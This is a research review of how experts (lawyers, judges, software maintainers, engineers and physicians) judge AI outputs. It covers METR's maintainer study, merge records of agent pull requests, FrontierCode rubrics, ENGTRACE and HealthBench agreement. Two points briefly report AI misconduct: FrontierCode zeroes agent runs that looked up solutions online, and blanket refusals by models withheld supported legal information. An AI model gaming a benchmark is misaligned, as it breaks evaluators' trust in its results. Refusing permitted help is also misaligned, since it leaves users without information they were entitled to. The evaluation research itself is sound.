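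A grader who only looked up the citation or checked that the cited rule contains a 30-day limit would pass this answer, but a lawyer who knew the exception would reject it. The mistake might not harm a client who appealed in the first month, but a client who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open.

Taranukhin and Shwartz say that the answer lacks legal warrant. A claim has warrant when the cited authority meets five conditions:

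- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies to this court, these parties and this stage of the case.
- It is current on the relevant date.
- It has the legal standing that the answer gives it.

In the example, "Rule 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit" has warrant and "you have 30 days to appeal" does not.

Small changes in the question can change what is wrong with the answer. For the user who sued the department, "you have 30 days" is a hidden error because it is false and a citation check would miss it. If the user had sued a private company, the same sentence would normally be right. If the user had not said who the other side was, a model could truthfully write that ordinary civil appeals are due within 30 days, but a lawyer might still find the answer unfit because it omits the exception for federal agencies.

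Other kinds of authority can also fail to support a claim, even when the source is genuine and on the right topic. An answer may present a dissenting judge's opinion as binding law, rely on a rule that has since changed, or cite a California trial court's order for a housing dispute in British Columbia.

Models should be able to foresee some of these rejections. The user named the department, so a model that knows both paragraphs of the rule can catch the mistake. If the question doesn't identify the other party, the model can ask or state the condition along with the deadline. Declining to answer is a poor alternative. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote and labelled 18 answers to six test questions, and found that blanket refusals avoided unsupported claims but also withheld procedural information that the law did support. The exercise shows that graders can judge whether a citation is real separately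 from whether a claim is warranted. It doesn't show how often models confuse the two, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers themselves.

### Accurate advice that lawyers call poor

The clearest recent evidence of lawyers rejecting correct statements of law comes from an audit of 23 chatbots. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built test conversations from 65 court cases about people who gave legal help without a licence. Four attorneys who specialised in immigration, foreclosure or personal injury each read ten conversations and commented separately on whether the chatbot had the law right and whether its service met the standards of legal practice.

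The attorneys found many false statements. They also considered some advice poor even though it described the law or procedure accurately, because it ignored the dangers that current irregularities in the legal system create for people who use it. These cases count here as rejections of correct answers, since the same reviewers accepted the statement of law but rejected the advice. Escher and colleagues report the attorneys' comments by theme without counts, so the study doesn't show how common such rejections are.

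In the foreclosure cases, users asked how to stop a forced sale of their home. Without finding out what the owner needed, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, a Gemini Pro model and the older Llama 3.3 recommended steps that would halt the sale, such as filing for bankruptcy. An attorney objected that a lawyer would first need to understand the owner's finances, whether there was an alternative to foreclosure, and whether a delay would help, for example by giving the owner time to sell the house for a better price.

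Other objections also concerned questions the chatbots had failed to ask. A personal injury attorney noted that chatbots did not ask accident victims about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them. In immigration cases, chatbots suggested real forms but omitted others that an application needs, so the authorities might reject it as incomplete. But an attorney objected when one chatbot did ask about arrests and overstayed visas, because the user's replies would not be protected as a conversation with a lawyer is.

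The attorneys may have been a strict audience. They had read the underlying court case before the conversations, and they could see which replies the researchers had labeled as unlicensed legal advice. Lawyers also have a professional interest in the matter. Escher and colleagues cite research showing that lawyers complain about unlicensed practice more often than consumers do. That interest would not make their objections wrong, but a model that predicts lawyers' verdicts would have to account for it.

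Some legal experts had already argued in the early days of chatbots that accuracy could not make certain advice acceptable. In August 2023, Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, held workshops with 20 participants, most of them practising attorneys and the rest law faculty, students and a researcher. The participants considered realistic questions from the public and chose among seven kinds of response, from refusal to recommending a course of action. They worked with sample responses and did not grade a model's actual answers. Their views of what models could do are therefore history, but several of their objections did not depend on the models' abilities:

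- If important facts were missing, even a correct account of the law could lead to bad advice.
- Chats with a model lacked the legal protection of talks with a lawyer, so a court could order the disclosure of what a user had admitted.
- Lawyers answer for negligent advice, even when they give it informally, while AI companies could disclaim responsibility. One participant concluded that uncontrolled advice from a model was illegal practice of law.
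- Some users might want help to evade the police or escape the consequences of a crime.

Most participants accepted legal information but had reservations about legal opinion. For example, a model could state that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington State, but it would be giving an opinion if it told a user that falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking could count as that offence. The opinion may be just as accurate, but it applies the law to one person's situation, which most US states reserve for licensed lawyers. By this standard, lawyers would object to much of what chatbots now write. Escher and colleagues classified 58% of the responses in their audit as legal advice that only a lawyer may give, and newer models gave it more often.

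Some of these objections would help a forecaster more than others. Every answer a chatbot gives to the public lacks confidentiality and accountability, so a model can easily predict that some lawyers will raise this objection, but that does not help it rank one answer above another. Missing facts and the step from information to opinion vary between answers and are often visible in the text, so they could help a model distinguish the answers lawyers will reject from those they will accept.

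Some of the knowledge behind lawyers' advice is unlikely to be in any text a model has read. For example, one workshop participant described a religious federal judge and said it helped Christian defendants to open their sentencing hearings before him or her with a prayer. Some participants opposed any use of language models for legal questions, while others wanted more helpful assistants. Those who used AI more often were more open to detailed, personal answers, so a forecaster might make better predictions by considering the reviewer's habits, such as how often they use AI, as well as the answer.

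### Judges who depart from the formal answer

Judges sometimes depart from what the law formally requires, even when no model is involved. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while students who had taken the same test resembled the model.

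Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the case concerned a passenger injured in a car accident while riding with a friend. The court had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied. The experiment varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to follow a rule or a standard. A rule ties the result to a plain fact, such as the place of the accident, while a standard requires the judge to weigh several considerations, such as which state has the closest connection to the dispute. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

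The judges made their decisions in an earlier experiment and did not review GPT-5's output. The comparison therefore shows that professionals often depart from the formally correct answer, but not that they would reject that answer from a model. A judge who had misread the law might well accept a correct draft after seeing the reasons for it.

One argument is that the departures are sound discretion. A standard deliberately leaves room for judgment, and Posner and Saran acknowledge that what they count as an error may be a judge exercising that judgment. Experience may also teach judges when a strict reading would be unjust. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He also argued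 that models learn from published opinions, which give the official reasons for a decision and may leave out the real ones.

The opposing argument is that many departures from the law are mistakes. Discretion should matter much less under a rule than under a standard. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they still made errors under it. According to Posner, they were inconsistent and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong. Sympathy is also a doubtful ground for deciding an appeal, because two defendants who did the same thing could receive different judgments.

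The judges' errors under the rule are hard to defend as discretion. Under the standard, we can't tell from the results whether a judge made a wise exception or a mistake, because the experiment counts both as departures. If judges regularly favour sympathetic defendants, a forecaster could learn to predict that, whether or not it is good law, but it could not learn to predict mistakes that vary from judge to judge.

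Posner and Saran also tried several prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the human judges, but none worked. GPT-4o is now outdated, and they asked it to act as a judge, not to predict what judges would decide. A model that applies the law strictly might still be able to predict the decisions of judges who often do not. But its predictions would often have to differ from its own answers, because GPT-5's answers matched the decisions of the 61 judges only about half the time.

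## Engineering: code that passes its tests but would not be merged

Software engineers can check an answer more mechanically than doctors or lawyers can. They write tests, short programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one. A project's test suite, the collection of all its tests, serves as a reference check that needs no human grader, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

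Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, usually accept changes through pull requests, in which a contributor proposes a set of edits called a patch. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the patch into the main code, asks for changes or closes the request. Maintainers may have to work with the code for years, so they also care whether a patch is easy to read, follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated code alone. A patch that fixes the fault can still fail on any of these counts.

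### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the two standards directly. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source projects. Each problem comes from a pull request that the project merged, and an automatic grader runs tests to decide whether a model's patch solves it. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects supplied 95 of the 500 problems.

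The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the 31 that had failed to check whether the grader was rejecting good patches, and found that it had done so on only one of 27 problems. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They were not told who or what had written each patch, although they may have guessed or remembered some of the human ones.

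METR asked the maintainers to review each patch as they normally would and either accept it or request changes, but told them to overlook missing tests because nobody had asked the models to write any. The maintainers also had to work without the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections probably concerned minor problems.

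METR treats the 68% as the highest acceptance rate a patch writer could expect from these maintainers, and divides each model's rate by it. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the problems, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The models' test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points higher afterwards. The approximate averages below follow from these two figures.

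| Average for the five models | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved according to the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Problems with a patch the maintainers would merge | 22.7% | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

On these figures, the maintainers accepted about 39% of the patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment. METR summarizes this by saying the maintainers would not merge roughly half of such patches.

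The adjustment is rough. It rests on 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's published error margins do not include this uncertainty. The method also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good patches. If they had mistakenly accepted one bad patch in ten, the share of test-passing patches that deserved merging would be about 51%, not 58%. Maintainers may also have rejected some human patches because the project's standards had changed since it merged them, which is not reviewer noise.

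Maintainers' objections to small remaining details explain only part of the gap. Even when METR counted every patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the models scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

Because only 68% of the 47 human patches were accepted, a model that recognised them all as code the project had merged, and predicted acceptance each time, would have been wrong on 15 of them.

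### Bad code and broken code

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. "Core functionality" meant that the patch had bugs or did not properly fix the problem, and "breaks other code" meant that it damaged something else in the project. Both are hidden errors, because the tests missed faulty code. "Code quality" meant that the patch was, for example, long-winded or did not follow the project's standards. Only the code-quality rejections are clearly rejections of correct work, and such a patch is an unfit answer in the terms used for medicine and law. METR also has a category for failures that the maintainers did not document, which could be hidden errors or unfit answers. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often maintainers rejected correct code.

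The mix of reasons changed from model to model.

| Model | Test-passing patches reviewed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more acceptable patches, but also more that passed the tests without working properly |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more acceptable patches, but on many problems the only fault was now code quality, where the earlier model had failed the tests |
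| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |

To predict the additional rejections of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code, a forecaster would have had to find bugs that the tests missed. For GPT-5's code, knowing the project's coding conventions would have helped more than finding such bugs. A model can learn these conventions from the project's existing code, and many projects also document them.

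The adjusted gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap may reflect stricter project standards or a stricter maintainer. A forecaster given some of that maintainer's earlier reviews could have allowed for either.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining quality problems. The study also covers only three projects and one way of running the models as agents. All five models are now outdated, and METR warns that newer ones might do better.

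The study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, but the difference shrank to 4 points, well within the margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best of their time. The evidence on the size of the gap is stronger. METR estimated the length of task that each model could complete in half its attempts, measured by how long a person would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

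### What merge records leave out

Four maintainers can review only a few hundred patches, but public projects have records of what happened to many thousands of pull requests written by AI agents. Each record contains a piece of work and a real decision, but the records are less useful for forecasting than they seem because the decision is often made for reasons unrelated to the work.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started with 11,048 closed pull requests by five coding agents in popular projects. They removed those without any human comment, which left 6,179 merged and 3,620 rejected. They read 717 of these by hand (353 rejected and 364 merged). Two people independently classified each one, and their agreement (kappa) on the rejections was about 0.90.

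| Agent | Rejections inspected | Clear failure by the agent | Workflow reason | No stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 153 | 37 (24%) | 69 (45%) | 47 (31%) |
| OpenAI Codex | 113 | 54 (48%) | 19 (17%) | 40 (35%) |
| GitHub Copilot | 57 | 19 (33%) | 17 (30%) | 21 (37%) |
| Cursor | 22 | 15 (68%) | 1 (5%) | 6 (27%) |
| Claude Code | 8 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All | 353 | 126 (35.7%) | 110 (31.2%) | 117 (33.1%) |

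A clear failure meant that tests or other automatic checks failed, or that a reviewer said the change did not work. These patches were wrong, so they do not count as rejected correct answers. Workflow reasons included duplicates, changes replaced by later work, inactivity and pull requests opened only as a test. In the last group, nothing in the comments, the checks or the circumstances of the closure explained the decision, and often a maintainer had closed the request without comment.

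A working patch that a maintainer refuses for its style or design fits neither of the first two definitions well. Such refusals may be among the unexplained cases, but the study gives no way to count them. High agreement between the people classifying the rejections does not help count these refusals, because it shows only that they read the records the same way.

The choice of labels greatly affects any forecast. Maintainers rejected 37% of the 9,799 pull requests. If the proportions in the sample hold for the rest, only 13% of all the pull requests were clear failures, or 25% if every unexplained rejection was also about the code. A forecaster that learned from the raw records could be perfectly calibrated for rejection and still greatly overestimate how often maintainers object to the code itself.

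Workflow reasons account for 45% of Devin's rejections and 17% of Codex's, but Peralta and colleagues think part of such differences comes from the projects, some of which have stricter rules and longer reviews. A model could therefore learn to predict rejection well from an agent's name without learning anything about the quality of that agent's patches.

*Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covers only pull requests meant to fix bugs. Of 8,106 such requests, projects had merged 65%, closed 26% without merging and left 9% open. The researchers read 326 of the closed requests and assigned each a main reason for not being merged. The table groups some of the rarer reasons and adds what a forecaster would have needed to know in advance.

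| Main reason for closing | Requests | What a forecaster would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Another pull request had solved the problem | 72 (22.1%) | What other contributors were doing |
| Tests failed | 59 (18.1%) | The test results |
| Fix was wrong or incomplete | 50 (15.3%) | Whether the fix worked |
| Review unfinished, never begun or without explanation | 46 (14.1%) | Whether anyone had time to review it |
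| Inactivity | 30 (9.2%) | Whether anyone would follow it up |
| Problem had low priority or no longer mattered | 26 (8.0%) | The project's plans |
| Build or deployment failed | 17 (5.2%) | How the project builds and releases its software |
| Maintainers refused the fix after review and revision | 16 (4.9%) | What the maintainers wanted |
| Other | 10 (3.1%) | Varies |

The 16 patches refused after review are the most likely to include correct work that was rejected. In these cases the agents had addressed the reviewers' comments, and the maintainers still decided against the result. One such patch would have made a program reread its configuration file whenever a task restarted, and the maintainers closed it after several rounds of review. The count is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 30, but either figure is less than a tenth of the closures. Alam and colleagues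 also do not say that all of these patches passed the tests.

An agent could have predicted some of the other closures without understanding maintainers' taste, by running the tests before submitting and searching for an open pull request on the same problem. But it could not have known that a colleague of the maintainer would post a better fix the following week.

Merges are also unreliable labels, because the record lists a patch as merged even if the maintainer would not accept its first version. Peralta and colleagues found that 56 of the 364 merged requests (15.4%) had needed a reviewer's help. In half of these, the agent revised its work after feedback, and in the other half, a reviewer edited the code directly. The help usually concerned missing tests, the setup of automatic checks or the project's conventions, rather than the code's main function.

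Maintainers also merge patches that don't do what they promise. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that nine of 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make software faster brought no significant speedup or made it slower. Most of the tests that came with the merged fixes also passed on the old code, so they could not show an improvement. Whether an agent's fix was merged was better explained by the project's past merge rate and the contributor's track record than by anything in the fix itself.

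A researcher using merge records to study rejections of correct code would therefore have to remove duplicates and abandoned requests, treat unexplained closures as unknown, and check separately that the remaining patches worked. They would also have to confirm that the reviewed version was the agent's own, before anyone helped. Few of the thousands of records would be left, which makes METR's approach of paying maintainers for a decision and a reason seem less expensive by comparison.

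### Turning a maintainer's taste into a rubric

Another approach is to ask maintainers for their standards in advance. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, did this for its FrontierCode benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the developer also wrote a rubric of what a patch must do before they would merge it.

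| What the maintainer wants | How the benchmark checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Tests that the agent has not seen; for more open tasks, a language model first adapts them to the names and wording in the patch |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code meets the project's formatting rules | The project's own build and checking commands |
| The agent's new tests are useful | The new tests must fail on the original, faulty code |
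| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change, sometimes with a check by a language model |
| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | An LLM judge compares it with written instructions |

The third check would have caught the useless tests in *Merged, Not Measured*, which passed whether or not the fault had been repaired.

The developer marks each rubric item as a blocker, which would stop the merge if the patch failed it, or a non-blocker, which only affects how good the patch is. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch receives the weighted total of the items it satisfies. Suppose a model attempts a task five times, fails a blocker twice, and earns 90%, 80% and 70% on the other attempts. Its pass rate is 60%, but its score is (0 + 0 + 90 + 80 + 70) / 5, or 48%. The published scores are averages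 of this kind, so they do not measure the share of patches a maintainer would merge.

One published task shows how a patch can behave correctly and still fail. The agent had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to a program's error output, and then use it for every warning in the code. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but the maintainer would not merge a patch unless it sent the whole message through the function. If somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go there.

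Tests of the program's output could not detect this fault, but the rejection looks predictable. The instructions asked the agent to bring all warnings under one function, which is usually done so that they can be changed in one place. The model also made the same choice repeatedly, so a forecaster who knew this pattern could have predicted the fault before the model wrote any code. Lu, Pan and colleagues did not ask the model whether the maintainer would object.

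Because a rubric's quality depends on its author, the team checked the rubrics for weaknesses. Each developer tried to earn a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution different from the expected one to see whether the rubric would unfairly reject it. Each also wrote four solutions of differing quality to show that the scores separated good from bad. An experienced colleague and a Cognition researcher then reviewed every task.

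The best results by version and subset are as follows.

| Version | Subset | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, June 2026 | Diamond (50 hardest tasks) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| Original, June 2026 | Main (100 hardest) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| Original, June 2026 | Extended (all 150) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
| 1.1, October 2026 | Main | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |

The other models scored much lower on Diamond in June, at 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 4.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The October figure comes from LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*, which tracks Cognition's published results. Better models can't explain all of the rise from 34.3% to 54.6% in four months, because the benchmark also changed. Version 1.1 gives a zero to runs in which the agent looked up the solution on the internet, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Cognition's public leaderboard has since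 moved to version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists separately.

Cognition has a commercial interest in how people measure coding agents, and its *Research* page says it also trains its own models for software engineering. It keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes it harder for outsiders to examine the rubrics. Its claim that FrontierCode misjudges far fewer patches than an older benchmark comes from its own analysis.

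Cognition says that the maintainers would approve any patch that satisfies their rubric. METR's results give some reason to doubt this, because the maintainers in its study rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged. Cognition's published scores come from tests and LLM judges, not from maintainers reading each patch, so it is still unknown how often a maintainer would disagree with the rubric.

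Written standards make rejection easier to predict. Once a rubric includes "send the whole message through the function", a model only has to check its patch against that line. Working out which lines a maintainer would write is harder. FrontierCode tests this indirectly by giving the agent general guidelines but not the rubric. If a patch fails, the model may not have foreseen the standard, or it may have known the standard but failed to meet it.

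Current models still break similar rules. For the benchmark *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), experts wrote tasks for codebases the agents had never seen and graded the results with rubrics. About one run in ten lost credit for breaking a rule that would lead a reviewer to reject the change. The strongest models lost the most credit, perhaps because a run has to earn credit before it can lose any. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored within one point of each other on another coding benchmark but almost 35 points apart on this one. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, so maintainers' standards explain at most part of that spread.

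### Correct results from faulty calculations

Engineers outside software can check a calculation line by line, though they cannot run an answer through a test suite. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of problems in chemical, electrical, civil, industrial and mechanical engineering, with the correct value of every intermediate quantity. Fifteen experts, three for each branch, marked 300 responses from five models to validate the benchmark's automatic grading. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 70B (2024) to Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both 2026).

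The engineers judged each step, the final answer and whether the reasoning as a whole was sound. They agreed more on final answers (kappa 0.97) than on individual steps (0.78). Both figures are far above the roughly 0.3 that the urologists reached on kidney stones, but the engineers had an easier job because each problem had a correct result they could calculate.

The experts rarely called the reasoning behind a right answer unsound. Gull and colleagues report that the correctness of the final answer predicted the verdict on soundness with an AUC of 0.974. The AUC compares sound and unsound responses in pairs. When the unsound response has a right answer, correctness can at best produce a tie, which counts as half a success. Since the AUC is only 0.026 below 1, at most about 5% of the responses judged unsound can have had a right final answer.

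Individual mistakes in responses with correct final answers were more common. The experts marked 178 incorrect steps in these responses, and 175 of them were calculation slips. For example, a response might print a wrong intermediate value without carrying it into the result. The experts seem to have forgiven most of these slips when they judged the reasoning as a whole.

Gull and colleagues also ran an automatic arithmetic check on eleven other models. It flagged at least one displayed calculation in 0.6% of correct answers from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 14.3% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 23.2% from Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model. These rates depend partly on how much working each model shows. Experts examined 189 of the flags and confirmed 171 as real slips. An engineer who has to sign a calculation might well reject it for a wrong intermediate number, particularly if a colleague could reuse that number.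 However, the experts in this study only graded the responses and did not decide whether to use them.

All the problems were exam-style. None required a design, where one engineer may prefer a cheaper beam and another a beam that is easier to install. The study therefore offers evidence about hidden errors but very little about unfit answers.

Models can miss faults that an expert would object to. Gull and colleagues took 60 correct solutions and misstated a rule in each without changing any number. For example, one solution to a problem about water flowing through a channel gave the hydraulic radius as the wetted perimeter divided by the area, when it is the area divided by the wetted perimeter. The numbers beside the formula still followed the correct rule. The automatic checks caught none of the 60 errors. Three LLM judges that examined all the altered steps caught 22 (Grok 4.6), 20 (GPT-5)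 and 8 (Claude Opus 4.5), and none of them raised a false alarm on the original steps.

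## How far physicians agree on what to reject

Unlike the engineers, physicians who grade health advice have no calculated result to check it against, and they often disagree. HealthBench, a test of language models that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians, and includes tens of thousands of physicians' verdicts. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to running the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is about to start insulin and is scared of needles. One criterion is that the response addresses this fear. The sample response mentions that modern insulin pens have very fine needles, and the guide counts the criterion as met. A physician could reasonably object that mentioning the needle's size does little to address her fear.

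An LLM judge normally applies the rubrics, but OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts to check the judge. The physicians marked 34 criteria that recur across conversations, on matters such as referring emergencies and asking for missing facts, as met or not met. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than physicians agreed with one another, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on a sample.

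*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed these verdicts, counting each criterion applied to one response as a case. The cases come from 3,671 conversations, according to *MeditronFO* (2026), which used the same verdicts to test another judge.

| HealthBench's physician verdicts | |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 60,896 |
| Cases | 29,511 |
| Physicians | 186 |
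| Physicians per case | 2 to 5, with a median of 2 |
| Share of verdicts that were "met" | 77.0% |
| Share of cases with a split verdict | 22.5% |

About 94% of the cases had exactly two graders. If we treat every case as having two, both physicians marked the criterion as met in about 66% of cases, both marked it as not met in about 12%, and they split in about 22%. So when one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second agreed only about half the time.

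These verdicts can't be counted as rejections of correct answers, because nobody had first checked the responses against a separate reference, and a physician who marks one criterion as not met might still use the answer. An answer can also meet the criteria and still be unacceptable. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single medical errors into responses to HealthBench questions and found that the rubric scores often stayed the same. In one of their examples, a response with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original. HealthBench shows how consistently physicians apply a stated standard, which is only part of deciding whether to accept advice.

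### A rough kappa

Borgohain and Mariathas do not give a kappa for the whole dataset, but we can estimate one. If two physicians each marked 77% of criteria as met and their verdicts were otherwise unrelated, they would split whenever one said "met" and the other "not met":

2 × 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 0.354

They actually split in 22.5% of cases. Kappa is the share of the expected disagreement that did not occur:

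1 − 0.225 / 0.354 ≈ 0.36

The estimate assumes that every case had two graders and that all physicians were equally lenient. Cases with three to five graders are more likely to include a disagreement, so the true agreement between pairs is probably slightly higher.

Three other panels help put 0.36 in context. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians per case judged whether responses from recent models met each criterion. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 reviewers, five of them doctors, whether the inserted errors would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

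| Study | What reviewers judged | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Whether a response met a criterion | 77.5% | about 0.36 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Whether a response met a criterion | 75.6% | 0.51 |
| *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Whether an answer was correct | 84.1% | 0.61 |
| Farrow and colleagues | Whether an error would change diagnosis or treatment | 69.2% | about 0.03 |

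The last kappa is also an estimate. The reviewers called about 80% of the errors important, so two people answering at random at that rate would have agreed 68% of the time, almost as often as the reviewers did. Chance agreement also explains why the Japanese physicians have a higher kappa than HealthBench's physicians despite agreeing slightly less often. Their figures imply that chance would have produced agreement in only about half the cases, compared with 65% in HealthBench.

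### Where the variation comes from

Borgohain and Mariathas used a statistical model to divide the variation in verdicts among its sources:

1. They scored each verdict as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The variance of these scores, a measure of how much they differ from their average, was 0.1807.
2. They estimated how much physicians differed in overall leniency. This accounted for 0.0043 of the variance, or 2.4%.
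3. They estimated how much the 34 criteria differed in how often responses met them. This accounted for 0.0286, or 15.8%.
4. The remainder was 0.1477, or 81.8%.

They interpret the remainder as noise in the physicians' judgments, partly from individual reactions to particular cases and partly from changes from one occasion to the next. But their model has no term for the case. Suppose a man with crushing chest pain is advised to call an ambulance in one response and to lie down in another. Every physician marks the first response as meeting the criterion on emergencies and the second as failing it. The physicians agree completely, but the difference between the two verdicts still goes into the remainder, because neither the physician nor the criterion explains it.

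The rough kappa of 0.36 means that about 36% of the variance is common to two physicians who grade the same case. The criterion accounts for 15.8 percentage points of this, which leaves about 21 for real differences between cases.

| Source of variation | Published model | With a rough estimate for the case |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's overall leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
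| Differences between cases that physicians agree on | Not separated | about 21% |
| Remainder | 81.8% | about 61% |

Some of the 61% could still be predicted. If a physician always wants a child with a head injury to go to hospital, a forecaster who has seen that physician's earlier verdicts could predict the next one. Only the variation in a physician's verdicts on the same case would be unpredictable, and HealthBench can't show how large it is because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas think it could be considerable. They cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and, for one borderline category, agreed with themselves only 53% of the time.

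The 2.4% for physicians covers only how lenient each physician is on average, so it can miss one who is strict about emergencies and relaxed about everything else. When Borgohain and Mariathas's model also accounted for physicians reading particular criteria differently, the share attributed to the criteria themselves fell by half.

The individual reviewer mattered far more in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which three psychiatrists rated 360 responses to invented messages about mental health. After training together for 90 minutes, they scored the responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. Depending on the quality, real differences between responses accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in scores.

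The psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a response made its limits clear. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for this, and explained in an interview that a high score required the model to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the second gave a 4.

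A forecaster who had seen a few of the stricter psychiatrist's scores could have predicted nearly all the rest. HealthBench's narrower yes-or-no criteria probably leave less room for personal standards. With only three psychiatrists, one psychiatrist's unusual standard also has a large effect on the results.

### Attempts to predict a split

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on, with little success. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, compared with 15.8% of the variation in their verdicts. No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably in how often physicians disagreed. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria that called for a value judgment than on factual ones, but this difference explained only about 1% of the variation in disagreement.

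They also trained two kinds of forecaster:

- One used surface features, such as the length of the response, the wording of the criterion and the number of graders. Its AUC was 0.58.
- The other used embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent the meaning of a text. These covered the conversation, the response and the criterion together. The best AUC for a forecaster trained on them was 0.485, no better than guessing.

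These results are weak evidence about what a current language model could do. An embedding compresses a whole conversation into a list of numbers, and a single missing warning may barely change it. Borgohain and Mariathas did not ask a model to read a case and estimate the chance that physicians would disagree. The labels are also noisy. Two physicians drawn from an evenly divided profession will agree half the time, so even the best possible predictor would not get a perfect score.

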